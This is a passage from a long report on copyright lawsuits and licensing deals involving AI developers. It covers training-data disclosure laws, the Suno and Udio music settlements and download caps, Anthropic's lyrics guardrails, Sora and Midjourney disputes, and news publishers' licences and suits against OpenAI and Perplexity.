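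The best reply is that deletion does not undo a completed infringement, but that training is not one. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright. Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, even though he assumed, in the authors' favour, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. If he is right, a model can contain a copy and still be lawful. Only the pirated download needs a remedy, and money and destruction are ordinary remedies. Utsunomiya and colleagues respond that AI models compete with the works they learn from and that developers could have bought licences. Alsup rejected both arguments, but appeals courts may disagree with him.

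If they do not, developers will want to know whether a model trained on disputed data can be repaired. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest saving the model frequently, so that a developer can resume from the last version made before the disputed data was added. This would work for data added late, but developers usually shuffle their main training data. A book collection included from the start would therefore affect nearly every saved version, and the developer would almost have to begin again. In practice, a legal release from the data's owners is much cheaper. It does not erase the infringement, but the owners who agree to it can no longer sue.

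### What developers say about their data

Developers that name their training data give potential plaintiffs evidence. In February 2023 Meta listed Books3 among the sources for its first Llama model, and the writers who sued it that July relied on the list. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published the same month as the suit, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Legal risk may have led Meta to disclose less, although it probably wrote most of the paper before it was sued. OpenAI had already withheld such details for GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

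The Anthropic case itself offers clearer evidence of legal caution. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into the data for various models, then took it back in April 2025. It also argued that a full account of its copying would be too burdensome. Alsup counted the missing information against the company. But lawsuits also reveal information that developers would never have published, and most of what the public knows about Anthropic's books comes from this one. A settlement before trial stops that process, so a deal can keep a developer's training data private even though the developer pays.

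The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of disclosure, scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because the 2025 edition included new companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges, made several indicators harder to satisfy. Part of the decline is real, though, because some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before. Stanford HAI reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

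Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, but they disclosed equally little about computing power, how people use their models and the models' economic effects. Copyright suits can't explain silence on those other subjects. Nor can they easily explain why IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 under the same US copyright law. Wan and colleagues attribute the spread in scores mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency. Trade secrecy is another motive. xAI has told a court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Fear of lawsuits is probably one of several causes of secrecy, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

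xAI was challenging a California law, AB 2013, that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year.

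The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must fill in an official template covering public datasets, licensed data, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data, and describe how they respected opt-outs. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five completed summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models since the duty began. Because no penalty was yet possible, publishing a summary may have carried more legal risk than withholding one.

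Several large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are already working to comply in California, according to CAIDP. But even full compliance would not help most authors. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the disclosures these laws require fall short of the laws' own goals. Neither law requires developers to tell an author whether a model learned from a particular book. Outsiders also can't easily check a summary by testing the model, because a model may have learned from a text without repeating it.

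Some members of the European Parliament want to give developers more reason to disclose what data they use. Jurcys and Fenwick report a January 2026 proposal under which courts would presume that a developer had used protected works unless it disclosed enough to prove otherwise. A developer that disclosed nothing about its data would then be easier to sue.

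## Music and video: deals that limit what users can do

The music settlements changed the companies' products, unlike Anthropic's settlement with book authors, which left Claude unchanged. Udio stopped its users from downloading their own songs as soon as it settled with Universal. Suno settled with Warner and later limited downloads and withdrew all its earlier models.

### The 2024 suits

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York in June 2024. The labels accused the start-ups of copying recordings on an "almost unimaginable scale" to "saturate the market", according to SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025). Neither company had published its training data, so Universal pointed to songs made on Udio that closely resembled hits such as Frank Sinatra's "My Way" and ABBA's "Dancing Queen".

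The labels named only 560 recordings in the Suno case. At the maximum damages of $150,000 a work, Suno would have owed $84 million, which it could have paid from the $250 million it raised in November 2025. The labels could try to add recordings once they saw the training data, but the injunction they also wanted was probably the larger threat.

Udio settled with Universal on 29 October 2025 and with Warner three weeks later. Warner settled with Suno on 25 November. No judge had ruled on fair use in either case, and Sony settled with neither company.

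### What the companies announced and what they kept private

The companies published press releases but not the contracts. The table compares the two deals with the most detailed announcements. The Udio terms come from Universal Music Group (2025), and the original Suno terms come from Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. The table also uses Suno's later statements.

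| Term | Universal and Udio | Warner and Suno | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past copying | A "compensatory legal settlement" | End of the lawsuit, no payment announced | The sums |
| Future payment | Licences for recordings and songs | A share of revenue | The rates |
| Training data | "Authorized and licensed music" | Licensed music and data on users' preferences | Which recordings, and whether artists could refuse |
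| Voices and likenesses | Not in the joint announcement | Only artists who opt in | What artists earn by opting in |
| Old models | Available until the new service opens | Retired in September 2026 | Whether either company will delete them |
| Downloads | None | Monthly caps | Whether the label can demand tighter limits |
| Detection | Fingerprinting and filtering | Watermarking and fingerprinting | What happens when a song matches |

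Warner's deal with Udio also covers both recordings and songs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). A piece of music usually has a separate copyright for each. A record label typically controls the recording, and a music publisher controls the song, meaning the tune and the words.

The financial terms are the least public part of these deals. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner as part of its deal, and the companies didn't announce a price. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the price was high, which could be a way of paying for past copying, or low, which could be a concession by Warner.

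Warner promised artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. This covers songs that deliberately feature a particular artist, but it does not clearly cover training. Suno and Warner have not disclosed how many songs Warner supplied or whether artists could opt out of training, according to *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026). Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that Suno did not choose the songs. The Copyright Alliance reported that Udio would train only on music from artists who opt in, but the joint announcement promises only that the music will be authorised and licensed. A label that owns a recording can often authorise its use without asking the singer.

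### What Udio's users lost

Udio became a closed platform, which Universal and Udio called a "walled garden". People can use its outputs on the platform but cannot freely download or distribute them. Udio also added fingerprinting, which reduces audio to a short signature and compares it with those of known recordings, much as YouTube's Content ID does.

Udio disabled downloads without warning, so subscribers who had paid to make songs for their own videos or albums could not download them. Many complained on Reddit or left. *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads*, an Associated Press story republished by the radio station AM 1460 The Answer, reports that Udio then reopened downloads for 48 hours. In its apology, Udio described itself as a small company in a complex field.

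Subscribers got more credits in return. Udio's *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership* lists 1,000 extra credits for each of them and a rise in the standard plan's monthly allowance from 1,200 credits to 2,400. People who used Udio for fun could make more songs for the same price, but this was little use to people who wanted to publish their music elsewhere, because they could no longer take it out of the service.

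### Suno's download caps

Warner accepted a looser arrangement with Suno. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told users in *A new chapter in music creation* (2025) that downloads would remain but would require a paid account and have monthly limits. Suno Studio, the company's professional editing tool, would keep unlimited downloads.

Suno's download limits took effect on 3 September 2026. Its *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* sets them at 20 songs a month on the Pro plan and 60 on the Premier plan. Free users get seven trial downloads in total, though Suno had originally planned to give them none. Paying subscribers previously had no limit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. A Pro subscriber's 2,500 monthly credits are enough to make about 500 songs, of which they can now download about 4%.

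Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains that the limits are meant to make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". Some people upload thousands of generated tracks to streaming services, often to collect royalties on fake plays. Most services pay royalties from a shared pool, so this leaves less for other musicians and labels. Universal and Sony cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new uploads in July 2026.

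The caps raise the cost of this practice. Someone who wanted 1,000 songs a month could previously get them with one Premier subscription at $24 to $30. Now they would need 17 subscriptions, costing at least $408, unless they exported through Studio or bought extra downloads more cheaply. But the caps do little to limit total downloads. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, and at 20 songs each they could still download 40 million songs a month, compared with the roughly three million new tracks that streaming services received each month in 2025. Suno has not published download figures from before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can measure the effect.

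### The licensed model

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired all earlier ones. Brody said Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and used no data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

It isn't clear exactly what data Suno trained v6 on. *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that v6 was trained on music from Warner, the German music company BMG and the French distributor Believe. But Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) lists only user data and Warner's music, and reports that Suno was just starting to add music from BMG and Believe. The Axios account is more plausible because Believe had announced its licence only the day before the launch.

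Suno says the user data records which of two generated versions of a song people preferred and does not include audio they uploaded. Brody also told Axios that v6 drew on preferences learned from earlier models. People formed those preferences by listening to songs from models that Suno had trained on unlicensed recordings, so v6 may benefit from those recordings even if Suno left them out of its training data.

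Universal and Sony make a related accusation in their latest suit, which alleges that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). If their argument is about indirect benefits of this kind, it is hard to win, because copyright restricts copying a recording, and a company can benefit from a recording without making a new copy. The labels would have a stronger claim if Suno used the old models' songs as training audio, but Suno's description of the data does not include that.

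v6 accepts images and video as well as text and audio, and can change a single line of a song on request. Users can still play and remix songs made with the old models. Opt-in products built around particular artists, the most novel part of Warner's announcement, have not yet appeared, and Brody calls them "phase two".

Suno will pay the labels and publishers, which will decide how to divide the money among artists and songwriters. Yildirim reports that the parties have not yet settled the financial terms. Warner's artists therefore had music in a commercial product before they could know what they would earn from it.

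### Universal and Sony's continuing case

Suno has admitted that it took training audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, a free downloading program. The labels added a claim over this in August 2026. YouTube hides the address of each audio file behind a rolling cipher, a code that it changes regularly. US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, with a penalty of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Suno replies that the labels are not entitled to bring the claim, and disputes whether the law covers the cipher. It also accuses the labels of using their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, describes this as a defence of copyright misuse, which can stop an owner from enforcing a copyright while the misuse continues.

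After seeing Suno's training data, the labels tried to add 61,026 works to their original case. Judge Dennis Saylor refused in August but suggested a separate suit. They filed one in September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The ordinary minimum award for that many works is about $45 million, but the maximum for wilful infringement is about $9 billion, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. As with Anthropic, the number of works has made an otherwise manageable claim large enough to threaten the company.

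Suno has asked Saylor to pause the second suit until a fair use ruling in the first. If he agrees, that ruling will decide much of both cases. One disputed point is market dilution, the theory that a flood of generated songs harms the market for music even if no single song copies another. The parties now have until 22 June 2027 to ask for judgment without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), although in June 2026 Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a ruling that summer. Sony is also suing Udio in two New York cases, the second filed after a judge refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

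Universal does not object to AI music in general. In September 2026 it licensed the audio company ElevenLabs for a service that lets fans remix tracks by participating artists (Universal Music Group, 2026). The clearest difference between Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's deal with Suno is that Suno's users can still download songs. That may be one reason Universal has not settled with Suno, though price could explain it equally well.

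### Musicians without a deal

The American Federation of Musicians, whose members include session players, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026. The union claims that the labels breached its collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*.

Session musicians usually sign away their rights in a recording for a fee, so they can't refuse a licence or negotiate its price. Their claim to a share depends on the union's contract with the labels. Featured artists have their own contracts, which may not say how a label must share income from an AI licence. The labels may argue that payments for past infringement are not licensing income. Because the settlements are secret, the union can't see how much of each payment was for past infringement and how much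 was for licensing unless the court orders the labels to disclose it.

Independent artists own their recordings, but most have too few to interest a developer, and many never registered them in time to claim statutory damages. The country singer Tony Justice brought proposed class actions against Suno and Udio in June 2025 on behalf of independent artists. After Universal's deal with Udio, the Artist Rights Alliance, a musician-led group, called licensing a positive step but said it "must be available to all music creators". Believe's licence partly meets this demand, because independent artists who distribute music through its TuneCore service can choose to take part. Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno as recently as April 2026.

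Suno has also approached independent musicians directly through its Spark programme, which supports them but requires them to promote the company and never criticise it, according to Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026). This limits their freedom to say whether Suno imitates them, though they are among the people best placed to judge.

Songwriters' collecting societies, which gather royalties for their members, have gone to court instead. Germany's GEMA won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026, and the Danish and Canadian societies have also sued. The publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno in August and said it did not intend to settle. Warner's settlement gave these owners nothing and did not reduce what they could claim.

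### Song lyrics

A lawsuit over song lyrics led to a limit on the output of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, but the limit did not end the case. Concord, ABKCO and Universal's publishing arm sued Anthropic in October 2023 over about 500 songs, because Claude reproduced the lyrics on request. They asked for an early court order to stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics and Anthropic from training on them.

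Anthropic and the music publishers settled the part of their dispute about Claude's outputs in an agreement that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails, the filters and other measures that stop Claude from printing protected lyrics, and to apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as they remain about as effective. If the publishers find that Claude still produces their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and tell them in writing what it will do about the problem or that it won't act. Anthropic did not admit liability.

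The agreement gives the publishers more than a voluntary commitment would, because Lee approved it and they can ask her to enforce it. But it doesn't commit Anthropic to a measurable standard, such as a maximum failure rate, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the guardrails have weakened. In March 2025 Lee refused the publishers' request for an early order against training, partly because they had not shown that the training was causing them irreparable harm.

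The publishers have since asked Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 songs through both training and outputs, and that neither was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they argue that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics and added guardrails only after the suit. They also claim that lyrics written by AI dilute the market for human songwriting. Unlike the book authors, who lost on training, the publishers allege that Claude gave users copies of their works. Lee heard the argument on 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by 24 October.

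The guardrails could help either side in that ruling. Anthropic can cite them as evidence that Claude no longer replaces licensed lyrics websites, and the publishers can reply that the guardrails prove Anthropic could have prevented the copying from the start.

The original publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, seeking over $3 billion for more than 20,000 works, and BMG and Round Hill filed their own suits. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026) reports that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued on 28 August over "tens of thousands" of songs. They name Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Ben Mann as defendants. They want Anthropic to destroy infringing copies and account for Claude's training data.

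These publishers' claims about downloading rely on Alsup's findings about LibGen and PiLiMi in the book case. Those findings stood after the settlement and showed other copyright owners what to look for. The guardrails agreement gave the publishers little reason not to bring the claims, because they seek damages for copying that had already happened.

BMG and Warner have now licensed music to Suno while suing Anthropic. A music company can therefore support AI developers that pay for its music and sue those that don't. In court, it can cite each licence it sells as evidence of a licensing market.

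### Sora and Disney

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, in an app on 30 September 2025. OpenAI initially let users make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owner objected, though copyright law normally requires users to get permission first. The app soon filled with videos of characters such as SpongeBob and Pikachu. On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised owners a share of revenue and more control, closer to an opt-in system. Three days later Charles Rivkin, the head of the studios' trade association, said preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'.

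OpenAI treated real people differently from the start. The app let users record their own face and voice and decide who could use them. OpenAI said that it blocked videos of other living public figures, but videos imitating the actor Bryan Cranston still appeared. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies announced that OpenAI had strengthened its protections. OpenAI also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. It made all these changes within three weeks, without a lawsuit from a studio or actor. OpenAI faced a credible legal threat and a credible risk of damage to its business, because it wanted Hollywood as a customer.

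Unlike the blocks, Disney's December 2025 licence would have let users put Disney's characters in their videos, though not actors' faces or voices. Disney would also have shown a selection of the videos on its streaming service. The planned three-year licence ended after a little over three months, when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney did not go ahead with its $1 billion investment.

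When Sora ended, the protections that OpenAI had negotiated for it lost their practical value. Other companies still offer video generators, and they had made no such promises to Cranston or Disney. In February 2026, studios raised similar complaints about Seedance 2.0, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance then promised stronger safeguards.

### The studios' suits against Midjourney

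Disney and the film studio Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September. Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are separate companies from Universal Music and Warner Music. The studios' complaints include images of characters such as Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman that Midjourney's users could generate with simple prompts.

The studios argue that Midjourney could easily block images of their characters because it already blocks violent and sexual images. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that Midjourney briefly stopped users from turning some images of the studio's characters into videos, then lifted the restriction and advertised the change as an improvement. If that is true, Midjourney would probably find it hard to argue that filtering is impossible.

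Midjourney answered that training is fair use and that the studios' own staff use its service. It also argues that its users, who choose the prompts, are responsible for following its rules. Some images of famous characters are lawful, including many parodies, but a filter that recognises Batman can't reliably tell a parody from a copy, so a strict block would also stop some lawful uses. The studios have little reason to care about those lost uses, and users are not parties to the case.

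### Which limits protect people

One way to tell whom a limit protects is to look at who can waive it. A limit mainly protects revenue if a label can waive it for a higher fee, and it protects the person whose face or voice is at stake if only that person can waive it.

Download caps protect revenue. Suno planned to sell extra downloads, so its cap is partly a way to charge users. Human musicians may also benefit if fewer generated songs compete for the royalty pool, but the caps don't help people whose voices are imitated. The lyrics guardrails protect the market for licensed lyrics, and publishers could agree to relax them as part of a licensing deal.

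Closed platforms also protect revenue, and they benefit people modestly because a fake song in a singer's voice spreads less easily if nobody can download it. Anyone can still record what their computer plays, so these platforms stop casual copying but not a determined fraudster.

Fingerprinting is weak protection for a voice because it finds matches with existing recordings, and a new song in an imitated voice isn't a copy of any recording. US copyright law has the same gap. It lets anyone make a new recording that merely sounds like an old one, so labels can't use their copyright in recordings to stop a convincing imitation, and singers rely on the right of publicity instead. Watermarks can help if streaming services check for them, because they identify a song as AI-made whatever it sounds like.

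The clearest protections for people are the opt-in rules for voices and likenesses and the exclusion of actors from Disney's licence. Even these partly reflect commercial limits, because a company can't sell a right it doesn't own. Warner may also earn money when artists opt in, which would give it a reason to encourage them. Artists who depend on Warner for promotion may find it hard to refuse, even if the contract lets them.

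People not covered by a deal depend on rules that a developer sets for itself. Suno blocks prompts that directly ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist, but Isbell accuses it in a class action of exploiting artists' identities without their consent, which Suno denies. Hetzscholdt writes in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* that Suno also faces a claim that it replicated Elvis Presley's voice and likeness. Users can still describe a voice without naming the singer, and Suno has not publicly promised to keep the block.

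## News: who is paid, who sues and what is sold

News publishers, unlike record labels, can offer AI developers a constant supply of new information. A model trained in the spring can't give the result of a summer election unless it can look up the news. Developers therefore want old articles for training and new ones to use in answering questions. Publishers often license these uses separately, and their lawsuits over them raise different legal questions.

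### What a publisher can sell

Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, keeps a dated list of news deals and lawsuits since 2023. Most of the deals combine some of four things: past articles for training, current articles for grounding answers, permission to display text with links, and the publisher's use of the developer's tools.

In July 2023, the Associated Press became the first major news organisation to sign with OpenAI, selling it a licence to train on an archive that goes back to 1985. Flat fees suit this kind of sale because a model usually keeps what it has learned from the articles after the licence ends, and a single article's contribution is hard to measure.

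Grounding means fetching published content when a user asks a question, so that the model can draw on it and cite it. Court papers usually call it retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The developer has to keep fetching articles, can count each use, and loses access when the licence ends. Publishers can therefore charge by use, and they keep some bargaining power after signing.

Display rights determine what users see. The Washington Post lets OpenAI show summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Bild, lets ChatGPT summarise paywalled articles.

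Publishers often get software as well as money. The Guardian can use OpenAI's technology to build its own products, and OpenAI agreed to help Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of People, develop an advertising tool. Some deals also include referrals of online traffic, according to CEPA. Software credits may cost a developer much less than their list price, so the announced value of a deal can overstate what the developer gives up.

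Grounding is probably harder to defend as fair use than training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief with Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The foundation argued, Rijo reports, that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. It wants chatbots to need the owner's permission to do this, according to C-Level's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026). A grounded answer can replace a visit to the original article, which is a harm the fourth fair use factor covers. But copyright protects a journalist's wording, not the facts, so a developer that reports the facts in new words has a good argument that the answer copies nothing protected.

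### From archives to live news

The early deals were mainly for training, or for both training and display. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Axel Springer, Le Monde, the Spanish group Prisa Media and Dotdash Meredith agreed that OpenAI could train on their articles and show them in ChatGPT. From August 2024 the emphasis moved to display. Condé Nast, Hearst, the Guardian and the Washington Post announced deals with OpenAI that covered the display of their journalism, with no mention of training. Le Monde's 2025 deal with Perplexity, whose product answers questions by searching the web, explicitly excludes training.

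Meta and Google have bought live news for their assistants. Meta signed deals with CNN, Fox News, USA Today and others in December 2025. Google began a paid pilot the same month, and more than 400 publications had joined by October 2026, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations firm. The tracker also cites a report that the Associated Press agreed in November 2026 to supply election results to Anthropic's Claude, but neither company has confirmed it.

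The shift happened partly because chatbots became search tools. OpenAI showed a prototype of its search product in the summer of 2024, and a search tool needs current news. Developers also already had many old articles. When the British parenting forum Mumsnet offered OpenAI a licence in 2024, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in data not easily accessible online, according to Mumsnet's founder.

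The shift is incomplete. Amazon's 2025 deal with the New York Times and its 2026 deal with Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and Express, both cover its models as well as live answers. A contract may also allow training even if the press release doesn't mention it.

Some deals now pay publishers according to how often AI products use their content. Microsoft planned a marketplace for such payments, with its Copilot assistant as the first buyer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Amazon also pays Reach by use, and Reach's chief executive told staff that this gave the company more control and visibility than a flat fee. Publishers whose articles an assistant often retrieves will do best from such deals. But the developer builds the system that chooses the articles, and the developer usually counts the uses too, so the publisher needs a right to check the figures.

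### Reported prices

Everything-PR's tracker lists a price for only about one in five deals. Most of these prices come from press reports that the companies have not confirmed. Large deals attract more reporting, so the known prices probably overstate what a typical publisher earns.

| Seller and buyer | Date | Reported price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Press estimate |
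| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Press estimate |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Press estimate |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press estimate |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years | Press estimate |
| Financial Times and OpenAI | April 2024 | $5 million to $10 million a year | Press estimate |
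| Times of India's publisher and OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year | Press estimate |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year | Press estimate |
| Informa and Microsoft | May 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then three annual payments | Company statement |

Both News Corp figures come from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. They are therefore more credible than most, though the company has not said what the OpenAI deal is worth. If both are right, News Corp could earn about $100 million a year from two developers for much the same journalism. Amazon's payment to the Times is a little under 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue.

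Both Indian deals fall within the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations in 2024. News Corp's higher price is the exception, and its deal covers dozens of titles in three countries. Some publishers get much less. Future, the British publisher of Tom's Guide, called its payment from OpenAI "not financially material". Village Media, a Canadian local news company, got funding, software credits and technical support from OpenAI, and neither side gave a cash figure.

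### The New York Times and the newspapers that followed

The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI for nine months before it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It wants damages and the destruction of every model trained on its journalism. OpenAI said the two sides had been close to a deal for "real-time display with attribution", the kind of deal it later signed with the Washington Post. The Times therefore turned down a sale of live news, or at least did not wait for one, and also sued over the use of its archive.

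In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In July the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly withholding other evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

In the two sides' September requests for a ruling without a trial, OpenAI reported finding 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, while the publishers said OpenAI took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). OpenAI's figure, about one conversation in 830,000, is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles in full. But it doesn't measure how often a summary replaces a visit to a publisher's site,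 or how many articles OpenAI copied for training.

On 23 October the publishers told Stein that neither training nor grounding on their articles is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also rejected the argument that publishers who put articles on the open web give others an implied licence to use them. The final written arguments were due on 6 November, and the schedule reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) included no hearing date. Stein had not ruled by early November.

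In June 2026, without waiting for the ruling, 35 other companies that own nearly 400 local and regional newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The group, led by the Long Island publisher Richner Communications, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the two companies copied hundreds of thousands of articles, including some behind paywalls, and that "not a cent" reached the publishers. The publishers want damages, the defendants' profits and legal fees, according to Constantin's *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (2026).

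The Seattle Times and Newsday also sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September, according to Abu-Fadel's *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). Both had been among the first newspapers to receive AI fellowships from a $10 million programme that the two companies funded in 2024. In October USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, and 13 affiliates sued OpenAI over articles from 19 newspapers. They want more than $250 million and the destruction of any GPT model trained on their work, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI* (2026).

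The filing deadline probably explains some of this rush. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and the Times's suit made the dispute widely known in December 2023, so a publisher that waited for Stein's ruling might have lost its claims over the early models. Filing now is also fairly cheap. The court has paused USA Today's case until it has ruled in others, so the company preserves its claim while the Times pays for most of the legal argument.

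### Perplexity and the suits over grounding

Perplexity's lawyers told the owner of the Chicago Tribune that the company does not train any models on its articles. The suits against Perplexity are therefore mainly about grounding, and they could produce the clearest rulings on it. News Corp's subsidiaries sued first, in October 2024, and a court refused to dismiss their case in August 2025. Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune followed. CNN sued in May 2026, after the two companies failed to agree on a licence, and claims that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 stories, videos and images.

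The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun alleges that Perplexity acquired 119,467 of its articles between February and June 2025. It wants ¥16,500 for each, about £9.9 million in total. It also wants compensation for lost advertising, because readers who get an answer from Perplexity have less reason to visit the newspaper's website.

Perplexity answered CNN that "You can't copyright facts". That is correct, but the publishers allege more than the copying of facts. The Tribune says that Perplexity's answers are sometimes identical or very close to its articles. The Tribune also sued under trademark law because Perplexity attributed invented stories to it. A ruling that grounding is fair use would not settle the trademark claim.

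Publishers have also begun to sue the companies that supply search results to AI developers. News Corp sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, in July 2026. The New York Times and three other newspapers sued it in November, alleging that Brave scrapes their articles and sells them to Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral and others. If they win, a developer could not avoid paying publishers for news by buying it from an intermediary.

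Gannett, Le Monde, the Independent and the Los Angeles Times agreed to license their content to Perplexity, several of them for a share of advertising revenue. News Corp, the New York Times, USA Today Co. and CNN each license to at least one AI company while suing another. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI companies to pay and would otherwise sue them.

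### Folha's suit and licence

Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's largest newspapers, sued OpenAI in São Paulo in August 2025. Folha's lawyer accused OpenAI of visiting its website every day, getting round its blocks and giving the content to ChatGPT users. Folha asked the court to stop the unauthorised use and order the destruction of models that use its work. In May 2026 Folha and its sister company UOL announced a commercial deal with OpenAI, and the suit ended.

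Folha had sued OpenAI but now has a deal with it. Everything-PR reports that ChatGPT gets Folha's journalism in real time, while Folha gets Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), business accounts and access to OpenAI's models for building products. The reported terms do not include the destruction of any model, and neither company disclosed a price. Christofoletti (2026), in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?* ("Who is UOL and Folha's deal with OpenAI good news for?"), describes the articles as training material. If both accounts are right, OpenAI obtained permission for the practices that Folha had sued over.

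Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also paid for past copying. The suit may have raised the price or merely led OpenAI to negotiate. Folha was an attractive partner even without the suit, and Google had included the newspaper in its news pilot in December 2025. Because the case settled, Brazilian courts also made no ruling that smaller newspapers could have used.

### Reddit

The discussion site Reddit sells AI developers access to posts written mostly by its users. Google has paid it about $60 million a year since February 2024, and OpenAI signed a deal three months later at an undisclosed price. Users keep the copyright in their posts, so Reddit can't easily sue scrapers for copyright infringement. Instead, it sells a direct feed of posts that is quicker and more reliable than scraping. The licence money goes to Reddit, not to the users.

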